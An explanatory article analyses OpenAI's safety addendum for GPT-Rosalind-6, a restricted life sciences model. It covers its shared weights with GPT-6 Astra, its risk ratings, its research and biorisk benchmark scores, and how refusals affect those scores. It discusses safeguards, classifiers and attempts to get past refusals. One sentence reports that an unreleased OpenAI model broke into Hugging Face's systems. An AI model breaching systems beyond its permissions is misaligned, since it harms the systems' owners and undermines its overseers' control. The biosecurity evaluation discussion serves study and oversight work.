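# OpenAI's safety report on GPT-Rosalind-6, its restricted life sciences model

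## What GPT-Rosalind-6 is and what OpenAI published

GPT-Rosalind-6 is a large language model for biology and drug development from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released it only to organisations it had reviewed and approved, and published a safety report on it, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Access is restricted because much of the knowledge that goes into a vaccine or a gene therapy is dual-use, which means it serves legitimate research but could also help someone cause harm. OpenAI trains its general models to decline many questions about such knowledge, and GPT-Rosalind-6 declines fewer of them. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site that reported on the addendum, OpenAI says the model still refuses requests for help in making biological weapons.

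OpenAI announced the first GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. At first only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the early partners. When OpenAI released version 5.5 on 3 June, it also opened the series to eligible organisations in other countries. On 11 September the company ended the "research preview" and made GPT-Rosalind generally available, though still only to organisations that pass its review.

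### The addendum

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI described its card for GPT-5.6, an earlier general model, as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the model's safety risks before deployment. The company writes these cards about its own products, chooses what goes into them, and collects them on a website called the Deployment Safety Hub.

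An addendum is a shorter report that covers what differs from a model already described in a system card. When it released GPT-5.1, for example, OpenAI wrote that the safety measures were largely the ones it had described for GPT-5, and used the addendum to publish updated test results. The parent document for GPT-Rosalind-6 is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, on what was then the company's flagship model. (Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got a card of its own on 17 November.) The Astra card is long. Its chapter on severe-harm capabilities begins on page 71, after chapters on attempts to trick the model past its refusals, on health advice, on false statements, on deception of users and on how well a monitoring system can follow the model's reasoning. In the addendum OpenAI goes almost straight to biology. It covers:

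- the model's data and training;
- three tests of useful research skill, in medicinal chemistry, in genomics and quantitative biology, and in applied life sciences research;
- eight tests of risky biological and chemical capability;
- cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", the ability of a model to speed up AI research;
- safeguards, including the rules on who gets access.

Four of the eight risk tests are sets of questions about laboratory protocols, virology and biosecurity. The other four concern particular biological systems: the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier; a human protein called SHP2; the entry of coronaviruses into cells; and how plasmids (small rings of DNA) and the viruses that infect bacteria evolve together. Only the question sets also appear in the risk chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the report on the previous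 version. The other four tests replace two older ones, one on telling working protein designs from failed ones and one on designing DNA sequences.

### The same weights as GPT-6 Astra

GPT-Rosalind-6 is, in one sense, not a new model. A language model's weights, a very large collection of learned numbers, determine how it behaves. The developer produces them by training the model at length on text and other data, then training it further (often called fine-tuning) to shape how it responds and which requests it declines. Developers often make a specialist model by continuing to train a finished general model on specialist material, which gives the new model different weights from the original.

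OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training GPT-5.5, its flagship model in the spring of 2026, on life sciences data. It also trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries" and relied on vetting customers as the main safeguard.

Infobae, citing the addendum, reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI added no training data or new fine-tuning. GPT-Rosalind-6 differs in its refusal boundary, the line between requests it answers and requests it declines, and in who may use it.

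The same weights can refuse more in one product and less in another because a model's answer also depends on its whole input, which can include instructions from the company that the user never sees. A developer can train a model to treat some of those instructions as a setting. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a setting of roughly this kind. For users it has flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI can make the model's refusal boundary "more conservative and cover a broader range of dual use risks". GPT-Rosalind-6 has to be less strict instead, and it is a reasonable guess that OpenAI uses the same sort of control to achieve this.

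GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra share the same weights, which affects how to read nearly every number in the addendum. If GPT-Rosalind-6 scores higher than Astra on a biology test, extra biological training cannot be the reason, because there was none. The gap must come from differences in refusals or test conditions, or from luck. Refusals explain a large part of it on at least one set of biosecurity questions, where Astra declined about three times as often.

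Comparisons with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 need similar care, because they set a newer general model against an older one that had special training in biology. A gain over version 5.5 is less surprising than it sounds, since that training had added little. In *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI put version 5.5 only one to three percentage points ahead of plain GPT-5.5 in genomics and medicinal chemistry.

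It also becomes less clear in what sense GPT-Rosalind-6 is a life sciences model. OpenAI's help page for customers, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, says the GPT-Rosalind family offers "deeper biological reasoning" than its general-purpose models. That could be true of version 5.5, which had the additional training. It can be true of version 6 (listed on the same page as "GPT-6 Rosalind Research") only in the sense that a scientist gets fuller answers, or gets them alongside better scientific tools.

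The main consequence for safety is that GPT-6 Astra also has the restricted product's biological capability, but with stricter limits on what it will answer. By vetting GPT-Rosalind-6 customers, OpenAI therefore controls access to a more permissive version of the model, not a more capable one. Someone who got past Astra's refusals and any other protections could in principle get much the same help, so the vetting's effectiveness depends partly on how well Astra's protections hold. Based on offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers, OpenAI says that Astra resists such attempts significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

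### The Preparedness Framework and the model's ratings

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to assess how dangerous a model might be and decide which protections it needs. It published the first version in December 2023. The version cited here, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement capabilities.

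Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's short definitions are that a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Under the fuller, more concrete definitions for biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT and its competitors. Because this baseline is fixed, OpenAI cannot argue under this definition that a model falls short of High just because rival models already offer the same help.

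A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's standard is a new agent comparable to those in the most serious class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model is also Critical if, once someone connects it to the right equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Critical differs from High in the kind of danger as well as its size, because the worry at High is that many more people could do what a few specialists can already do.

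OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

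OpenAI can rate a model High as a precaution, without having shown that the model is dangerous. When it released ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that could operate a web browser, OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could give meaningful help of the relevant kind.

OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, Infobae reports. Although the model is intended for biologists, it has the same weights as Astra and therefore the same underlying ability in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems,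 without a person directing each step. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did not raise this concern because its cybersecurity skills were at or below those of GPT-5.5.

Indirect evidence suggests that GPT-Rosalind-6 fell short of the High threshold for AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was the first model it had deployed externally to meet that threshold. GPT-Rosalind-6 had come out some weeks earlier.

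In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after it had found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and after another, unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* and Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, both reported the announcement. The April 2025 text still appears to be the latest published version, and OpenAI used the same two levels when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

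### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Model-level safeguards are protections, mainly refusals, that the developer trains into the model. System-level safeguards operate around the model and include classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. For example, when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that evaluates AI models, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the "API-level biological content filtering" (an API is the channel through which other software sends requests to a model). OpenAI could do this without changing the model because the filter was a separate layer.

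The two kinds of safeguard have different weaknesses. A user may be able to get around a model's trained refusal with a clever enough prompt. A classifier does not depend on the model refusing, but it can miss harmful content, and it covers only requests that pass through it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it uses several layers so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert.

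GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had fewer layers of safeguards than OpenAI's flagship models. OpenAI trained it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and used classifiers and other signals to look for misuse. But it did not deploy the automated monitors that can block unsafe answers in real time on its more widely distributed models. This meant fewer interruptions for legitimate biologists, but if a customer's employee asked for something dangerous and the model failed to refuse, no automated system would block the answer.

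OpenAI has since varied the outer layers while keeping the model the same. It now offers the 5.5 model in two access tiers, Research and Discovery, and says on its help page that Discovery has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. GPT-Rosalind-6 is available only in the Research tier.

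## Tests of useful research skills

The addendum first reports how well the model does the work that approved customers want it for. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-6 the same three tests, and the newer model did much better on each. Infobae reports that the score rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, which involves turning molecules into usable drugs; from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomic data analysis, with one attempt per problem; and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks that practising scientists had contributed.

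OpenAI developed and ran the tests itself, and it ran the genomics test in a different configuration from the one customers use. It reported results at the largest reasoning budget it tried, which let the models write out the most working before they answered. Customers who use a lower reasoning setting should expect worse results, sometimes much worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), which describes a recent version of the genomics test, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning level and fewer than 10% at its lowest.

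### The tasks and the grading

MedChemBench is OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test. A medicinal chemist improves a promising molecule by making and testing many variants, and a change that helps one property often harms another. For example, a variant may act more strongly on its target but break down too quickly in the body. In June, OpenAI said the test covered reading chemical structures, predicting a compound's potency, toxicity and behaviour in the body, weighing such properties against each other, and working out how to make a given molecule.

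That version is internal, but OpenAI has since released a public benchmark under the same name, with 99 problems drawn from 117 papers and patents. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a problem about PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers study as a drug target. The model receives molecular structures and earlier experimental results, and must predict how strongly three related compounds block PRMT5 in cells, how readily they cross a cell barrier, and how fast liver enzymes break them down. Later experiments, whose results OpenAI withheld from the model, showed that one compound blocked the protein at a lower concentration, while another crossed the barrier more readily and lasted longer. Predictions earn partial credit based on how close they are to the measured values.

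The genomics test, GeneBench, is more like a small research project. The model gets a workspace with data files, standard analysis software and a short description of an experiment. It has to do the whole analysis and give a final answer. The data contain realistic faults, such as samples with swapped ancestry. One outside reviewer thought most of the models failed because they were not cautious enough about such faults.

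GeneBench-Pro, the harder version that OpenAI published on 30 June, has 129 problems. OpenAI simulated the data, so it knows the true answers. With real data, several defensible analyses may give different results, and a grader may penalise a model for a reasonable choice that differs from the author's. Simulation let OpenAI check that reasonable choices lead to an accepted answer and that plausible mistakes do not. Grading is automatic. OpenAI sent 82 of the problems to outside experts, and its reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours.

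The third test, LifeSciBench, covers a wider range of work, from interpreting data to planning clinical trials. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues describe 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Each task has a rubric that lists, on average, about 25 features that earn or lose points.

In an example OpenAI published in June, a company is preparing to meet the US Food and Drug Administration about a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. It wants to know where a sceptical regulator would attack its evidence. The rubric gives 24 of its 100 points for spotting problems in how the company measured the therapeutic protein, 22 for explaining why more of the protein does not necessarily benefit patients, and 12 for criticising the comparison with patients outside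 the trial.

Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Buntz that GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, grades the answers against these rubrics. Liu and colleagues compared a sample of the automatic grades with experts' grades. A detailed rubric also leaves less room for a grader's taste than a general question about quality. Liu and colleagues report each model's mean score, which is the average share of rubric points it earned, and its pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which it earned at least 70% of the points. The GPT-Rosalind model they tested had a mean score of 57.6% and a pass rate of 36.1%.

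### Whether the scores are comparable

One way to find out where GPT-Rosalind-6's improvement comes from is to compare it with OpenAI's general models. The launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on tests with the same names. The table shows them beside the scores from the June system card and the October addendum.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June) | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (October) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
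|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 28.9% | 47.4% | 49.3% | 49.6% |
| Genomics | 21.6% | 16.7% | 32.3% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 44.0% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 61.3% |

Scores from different OpenAI reports may not be comparable, even when the test has the same name. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 19 points lower on LifeSciBench in October than in OpenAI's June card. Comparing the June figure with GPT-Rosalind-6's 61.3% would make the new model look slightly worse. OpenAI may have changed the set of tasks, or it may have reported something like a mean score the first time and a pass rate the second. The genomics score probably fell because OpenAI switched to GeneBench-Pro, which came out four weeks after the June card. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that new scores on a different group of tests should not generally be compared directly with scores from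 earlier system cards.

OpenAI specified "LifeSciBench Gold v1", "GeneBench Pro v13" and the internal MedChemBench for Astra and Sol. Infobae gives no version numbers for the addendum's scores, but the scores very likely come from the same versions. GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra share their weights, and their scores are within one point of each other on all three tests. Such close scores would be unlikely if the versions differed, because a change of version can change a score considerably. For example, Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit on the public MedChemBench.

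### Where the improvement comes from

GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra share weights, so their scores should be nearly equal, with only refusals, test conditions and luck to separate them. Their genomics scores differ by 0.6 of a percentage point, which is less than one problem in a set of 129. OpenAI's own figures for a single model have changed by more than that. Vellum, an AI software company, reported GeneBench-Pro scores of 37.8% for Astra and 28.7% for Sol in its account of the launch, while OpenAI's page now lists 37.1% and 32.3%.

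GPT-Rosalind-6's readiness to answer more questions therefore brought no clear gain on these tests. OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of the comparison because they refused most of the questions, but Astra evidently did not. Perhaps ordinary research tasks seldom involve the subjects Astra declines, and Liu and colleagues say that they excluded or restricted material that could create biological risks if it spread. Astra may also have refused less in testing than it does in public use, since OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, where instructions and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT.

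Most of the improvement over GPT-Rosalind-5.5 seems to come from progress in OpenAI's general models. If the models took the same versions of the tests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by 18.5 points in medicinal chemistry, 15.6 in genomics and 15.9 on LifeSciBench. Those leads equal 74% to 92% of the gains OpenAI later reported for GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI published Sol's first GeneBench-Pro result less than four weeks after releasing GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so the general model overtook the specialised one quickly.

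Special training had achieved much less. In the June card, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 led GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points on LifeSciBench, in addition to its small leads in medicinal chemistry and genomics. Liu and colleagues found a larger advantage in LifeSciBench pass rates, 36.1% against 25.7%. The first GPT-Rosalind's lead on BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, was also narrow. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* gives its score as 75.1%, against 73.2% for GPT-5.4. On GeneBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 while producing 31% less text.

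The comparison suggests that ordinary Astra would do about as well as GPT-Rosalind-6 on work of this kind. A laboratory has a stronger reason to apply for GPT-Rosalind-6 if it needs answers to dual-use questions that Astra declines. OpenAI added no special training to GPT-Rosalind-6, so the comparison doesn't show whether such training is still worthwhile. A version with further training in biology might have beaten both models.

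The general models also improved by very different amounts on the two versions of MedChemBench. Astra leads Sol by about 2 points on the internal version and by 25 on the public one. Part of the credit on the public version is for reconstructing molecules correctly from drawings, and Astra earned 95.4% of that credit. On one problem, which required assembling a molecule with an 18-atom ring, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts and Sol in none. Chemists who mainly need a model to read structures would see a much bigger improvement from Sol to Astra than those whose work resembles the internal test.

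### The missing wet-lab test

The June card included a fourth test of useful skill, Labwork Bench, which OpenAI does not list in the contents of the addendum. The model has to connect a change in a wet-lab procedure, meaning one that uses physical samples, with its effect on the result. Scientists use this skill to find out why an experiment failed and to improve one that works. Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's life sciences product lead, told Buntz that the test draws on changes scientists had made to their own procedures. The test data are proprietary, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on the answers.

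GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on Labwork Bench and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Special training had helped more on this test than on the other three in the June card. GPT-Rosalind-6 had no such training, so a score for it would have been especially informative, but the addendum doesn't report one. There may be an innocent reason, such as a revision of the test. The addendum still includes questions about laboratory procedures among its tests of risk.

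A week after the release, OpenAI introduced another wet-lab benchmark, BioBasicsBench, with 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* justifies the benchmark on the grounds that many older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

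### From test scores to laboratory productivity

GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 37.7% in genomics, so it got more than six in ten problems wrong. A scientist who does not already know the answers cannot tell from the score which ones are wrong. OpenAI estimated in June that solving a GeneBench-Pro problem would cost thousands of dollars in expert time but only several dollars in computing. The estimate omits the cost of checking the model's answer, which could require an expert to repeat much of the analysis. OpenAI described the agents of the time as too unreliable to replace human experts, though it expected even partial automation to be valuable.

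Some failures are hard to spot. Liu and colleagues found 109 LifeSciBench tasks on which GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time but still earned at least half the points. They suggest that its answers were scientifically plausible but missed a requirement, relied on the wrong evidence or left a calculation incomplete. Laboratories keep much of their evidence in files, but the model passed only 28.1% of the tasks that came with files or web links, compared with 45.1% of those with text alone. In medicinal chemistry, Astra earned only about half the credit for selecting compounds and predicting numerical properties on the public MedChemBench. A laboratory has to select compounds before it spends money on synthesizing them.

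LifeSciBench may also understate the models' usefulness because it allows only one reply, while a real user can correct a misunderstanding, supply a missing detail or ask for another analysis. Liu and colleagues note that research also depends on new data, collaboration and money, and they advise against reading the scores as a direct estimate of research impact. They suggest studying models in live research settings to see whether higher scores go with higher productivity.

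OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, dated 24 November, reports that GPT-6 models designed proteins and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. This is stronger evidence of practical skill than a rubric score, because the designs had to work in an experiment. It does not show how much time or money the model would save a drug company.

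## Question tests of risky knowledge and how refusals are counted

After the tests of useful skill, OpenAI reports four sets of questions that bear on the High rating in biology and chemistry, which applies to models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI thinks that one of the main obstacles for these novices is a lack of laboratory skill, particularly in troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed) and tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that scientists learn at the bench and rarely write down). The tests therefore require the model to do roughly what an experienced colleague does for a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong.

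### The four tests

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about common published laboratory procedures. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, originally wrote them as multiple-choice questions. OpenAI removed the choices, so the model has to write a short answer, which is harder and closer to real use. Each question gives a procedure with a serious error and the result of following the procedure, and the model has to work out how to fix it.

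TroubleshootingBench has the same purpose but uses procedures that are not available online. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They then wrote 156 questions, three for each of the 52 procedures. Each question describes a realistic mistake in carrying out the procedure and the failure that followed. A model that had only memorised the published literature should do badly.

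OpenAI made the biorisk knowledge set with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published it. (The GPT-6 Astra card lists it as "Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting".) Its 60 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat. For some questions, an outsider would have to track down whoever wrote the relevant papers or know people in the field. For others, only someone who had tried the procedure would know the answer. Of the four tests, this one is closest to the danger OpenAI is trying to measure, and it also draws the most refusals.

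The virology questions come from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for one wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. The model reads a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. It gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works because even four statements allow 16 combinations, whereas a guesser would get a quarter of the Gryphon questions right. SecureBio chose virology methods with dual-use potential but left out overtly hazardous material, so a model has less reason to refuse.

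### The thresholds and the test GPT-Rosalind-6 did not pass

OpenAI compares each score with an indicative threshold and treats reaching it as a sign, but not proof, that a model has reached the High level. On three tests, the threshold is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, someone who did better than about four in five of the experts OpenAI or SecureBio tested. The biorisk threshold is 80%, which is how often the experts' most common response to a question was right. OpenAI scores models on this set similarly, using the most frequent of 32 answers to each question. The published scores on the other tests are for a single attempt.

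Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench and 19 took ProtocolQA Open-Ended, so one or two unusually good scientists could noticeably shift the 80th percentile in those baselines. SecureBio's virology baseline comes from 36 experts, who averaged 22.1%.

The table lists each threshold with the scores of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and Astra. OpenAI gives no credit for a refusal in the raw score but counts it as a correct answer in the refusal-adjusted score.

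| Test | Questions | Threshold | GPT-Rosalind-5.5, raw | GPT-6 Astra, raw | GPT-6 Astra, refusal-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 53.3% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 60 | 80% | 81.1% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Multi-select virology | 322 | 31% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.1% |

Infobae gives GPT-Rosalind-6's score only for the biorisk set, at 78.3% raw and 85.0% adjusted for refusals. It also reports that the model exceeds three of the four thresholds after the adjustment.

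The one threshold GPT-Rosalind-6 misses is almost certainly ProtocolQA Open-Ended, where Astra falls more than eight points short even with every refusal counted in its favour. Astra clears the virology and TroubleshootingBench thresholds by a wide margin even on its raw scores, and GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights and refuses less, should too. GPT-Rosalind-6 passes the biorisk threshold on the adjusted score.

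ProtocolQA is a slightly odd test to fail, because its procedures are well known and its errors are blatant. The 80th-percentile score among human experts was 54%, against 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Yet Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench's unpublished procedures than on ProtocolQA's published ones. Memorised protocols cannot explain this, since they would help most on ProtocolQA. Stricter marking of the short answers could explain it, but that is a guess.

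OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because it believes that the biorisk set may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation. A saturated test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones, which can happen at scores well below 100% if the questions that models still get wrong are ambiguous or have doubtful answer keys. Without the two tests, OpenAI would have one pass and one failure left, and would depend more on its other evidence, such as studies of people doing laboratory work.

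OpenAI rates the models High for now as a precaution. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had the same pattern of three passes and one failure against these thresholds, so GPT-Rosalind-6's result is not a sign of new danger.

### The biorisk result, question by question

Whether GPT-Rosalind-6 crosses the 80% threshold on the biorisk set depends on how refusals are counted. Its raw score is 78.3%, and its refusal-adjusted score is 85.0%.

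OpenAI counts refusals as successes in these tests because it trains its models to decline some dual-use requests or to give safe but incomplete answers. In the raw score, a model that withholds an answer it knows looks the same as one that doesn't know it. The raw score could therefore make a model look harmless even if someone who got past its refusals could obtain risky knowledge from it. OpenAI uses automated probes to find the refusals, and calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound on performance".

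According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions, but OpenAI's adjustment for refusals raises the score by only 6.7 points, from 78.3% to 85.0%. The likely explanation, inferred from the arithmetic, is that the scores count questions while the refusal rate counts individual answers. With 60 questions, 78.3% is 47 questions and 85.0% is 51, so the adjustment added four. No whole number of questions out of 60 gives 9.4%, since five would be 8.3% and six would be 10%. However, the model answered each question 32 times, and 180 refusals among those 1,920 answers would be 9.4%.

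A model may refuse a question on some attempts and answer it on others. If it refuses on five of 32 attempts and picks the same option on the other 27, that option is still its most frequent answer, so the five refusals raise the refusal rate without changing the adjusted score. Four questions that the model refused on every attempt would account for 128 of the 180 refusals, and the other 52 could be spread across questions that it usually answered.

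Astra's figures fit the same explanation. Its raw score of 63.3% is 38 of the 60 questions and its adjusted score of 90.0% is 54, so the adjustment added 16. Its refusal rate of 29.2% would be about 560 of 1,920 answers, a little more than the 512 that 16 fully refused questions would produce. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's score of 81.1% fits less well because it is not a whole number of questions out of 60, though it could be an average over several runs.

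GPT-Rosalind-6 got 47 questions right, one short of the 48 that make exactly 80%. Random guessing on the four questions credited as refusals would be expected to add one correct answer, which would bring the model level with the experts. Even someone who thinks OpenAI's adjustment is too generous can therefore reasonably treat the model as having reached the threshold.

Sixty questions are too few for a precise comparison with the threshold. A score near 80% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, if the questions are treated as a sample of all those Gryphon might have written. Both 78.3% and 85.0% are well within that margin. The result supports the claim that the model does about as well as the experts' joint answers on this material, but it cannot show that the model is better or worse.

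### Two refusal policies on the same weights

GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra share their weights, so comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment on refusals. A new model usually differs from an old one in knowledge, reasoning and refusals, so a developer comparing the two can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Credited as refusals | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
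|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 6 | 16 | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 47 | 9 | 4 | 78.3% | 85.0% |

Question counts inferred from the percentages suggest that GPT-Rosalind-6 answered about 12 questions that Astra had refused. If the two models' results on the other questions were the same, GPT-Rosalind-6 got nine of the 12 right and three wrong. OpenAI makes the adjustment because Astra refused some questions it could have answered correctly. But the adjustment also gives Astra credit for refused questions it would have got wrong, so Astra's adjusted score is higher even though it has no more knowledge.

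The adjusted score is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable, because a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. When OpenAI published Astra's results, it warned that some scores had jumped mainly because of the model's safety training rather than greater capability. The score makes more sense as a test of whether safeguards are needed, since it errs towards too much protection.

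GPT-Rosalind-6's results also measure Astra's knowledge better than Astra's own test does. The raw score counts every refusal as wrong and the adjusted score counts them all as right, so the true score lies between the two. That range is 63.3% to 90.0% for Astra and 78.3% to 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI could narrow the range further by testing a helpful-only model, an internal version without the usual refusals, which it already uses to test for Critical capability in biology.

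The experiment is not perfectly controlled, because the two products could have run with different instructions, tools or reasoning budgets as well as different refusal settings. Astra's 63.3% already appeared in its September card, so OpenAI may have tested the two models some weeks apart. Chance also affects the results, though making 32 attempts at each question reduces its effect.

Classifiers and other protections outside the model could also differ. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of one model that share the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. On one high-risk task, an early variant with the biological classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests, while the variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. Such filters are probably not the main cause on the biorisk set, since OpenAI attributes Astra's refusals there to training.

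Infobae describes GPT-Rosalind-6 as a model that refuses less, which is true compared with Astra but not with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its predecessor. Version 5.5 declined 1.8% of the biorisk questions, about a fifth of the new model's rate. This is consistent with OpenAI having trained version 5.5, but not version 6, to refuse less. A laboratory that moves from 5.5 to 6 should expect more refusals on questions of this kind, even though the laboratory has passed the same sort of review.

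The comparison with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 shows no clear growth in risky knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's raw score was 81.1%, and the new model's true score probably lies between 78.3% and 85.0%, so the new model could be slightly worse or slightly better. If the test is saturated, it could not measure much improvement. On TroubleshootingBench too, Astra's raw score is below GPT-Rosalind-5.5's and its adjusted score is above it.

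### Counting refusals as right, or leaving them out

SecureBio handles refusals differently. Its refusal-corrected accuracy leaves refused questions out of the calculation, so the score is the share of answered questions that the model got right. If a model gets *R* questions right and refuses *F* out of *N*, the three possible scores are:

- raw score: *R* / *N*
- refusal-adjusted score (OpenAI): (*R* + *F*) / *N*
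- refusal-corrected accuracy (SecureBio): *R* / (*N* − *F*)

Suppose three versions of a model have the same knowledge, and each would get 70 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The first answers every question. The second refuses 20 questions, of which it would have got ten right. The third refuses 90 questions and gets nine of the remaining ten right.

| Invented version | Right | Wrong | Refused | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted | Refusal-corrected |
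|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Refuses 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Refuses 90 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 9% | 99% | 90% |

SecureBio's score always falls between the other two or equals one of them. SecureBio in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on those it answered. This assumption is less extreme than OpenAI's, but the resulting score can still be too high or too low. In the example, the second version refused questions that were harder for it than average, so the corrected score is five points too high. If it could have answered all 20 refused questions correctly, it would have got 50 of the remaining 80 right, and the corrected score would have been 62.5%, which is too low.

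The problem becomes serious when a model refuses most of a test. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, an early version of GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. Two models had higher refusal-corrected accuracy, but Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. Nobody can tell from those scores which model knows most. SecureBio's charts mark such results with a fainter point above 25% refusals and a warning sign above 90%.

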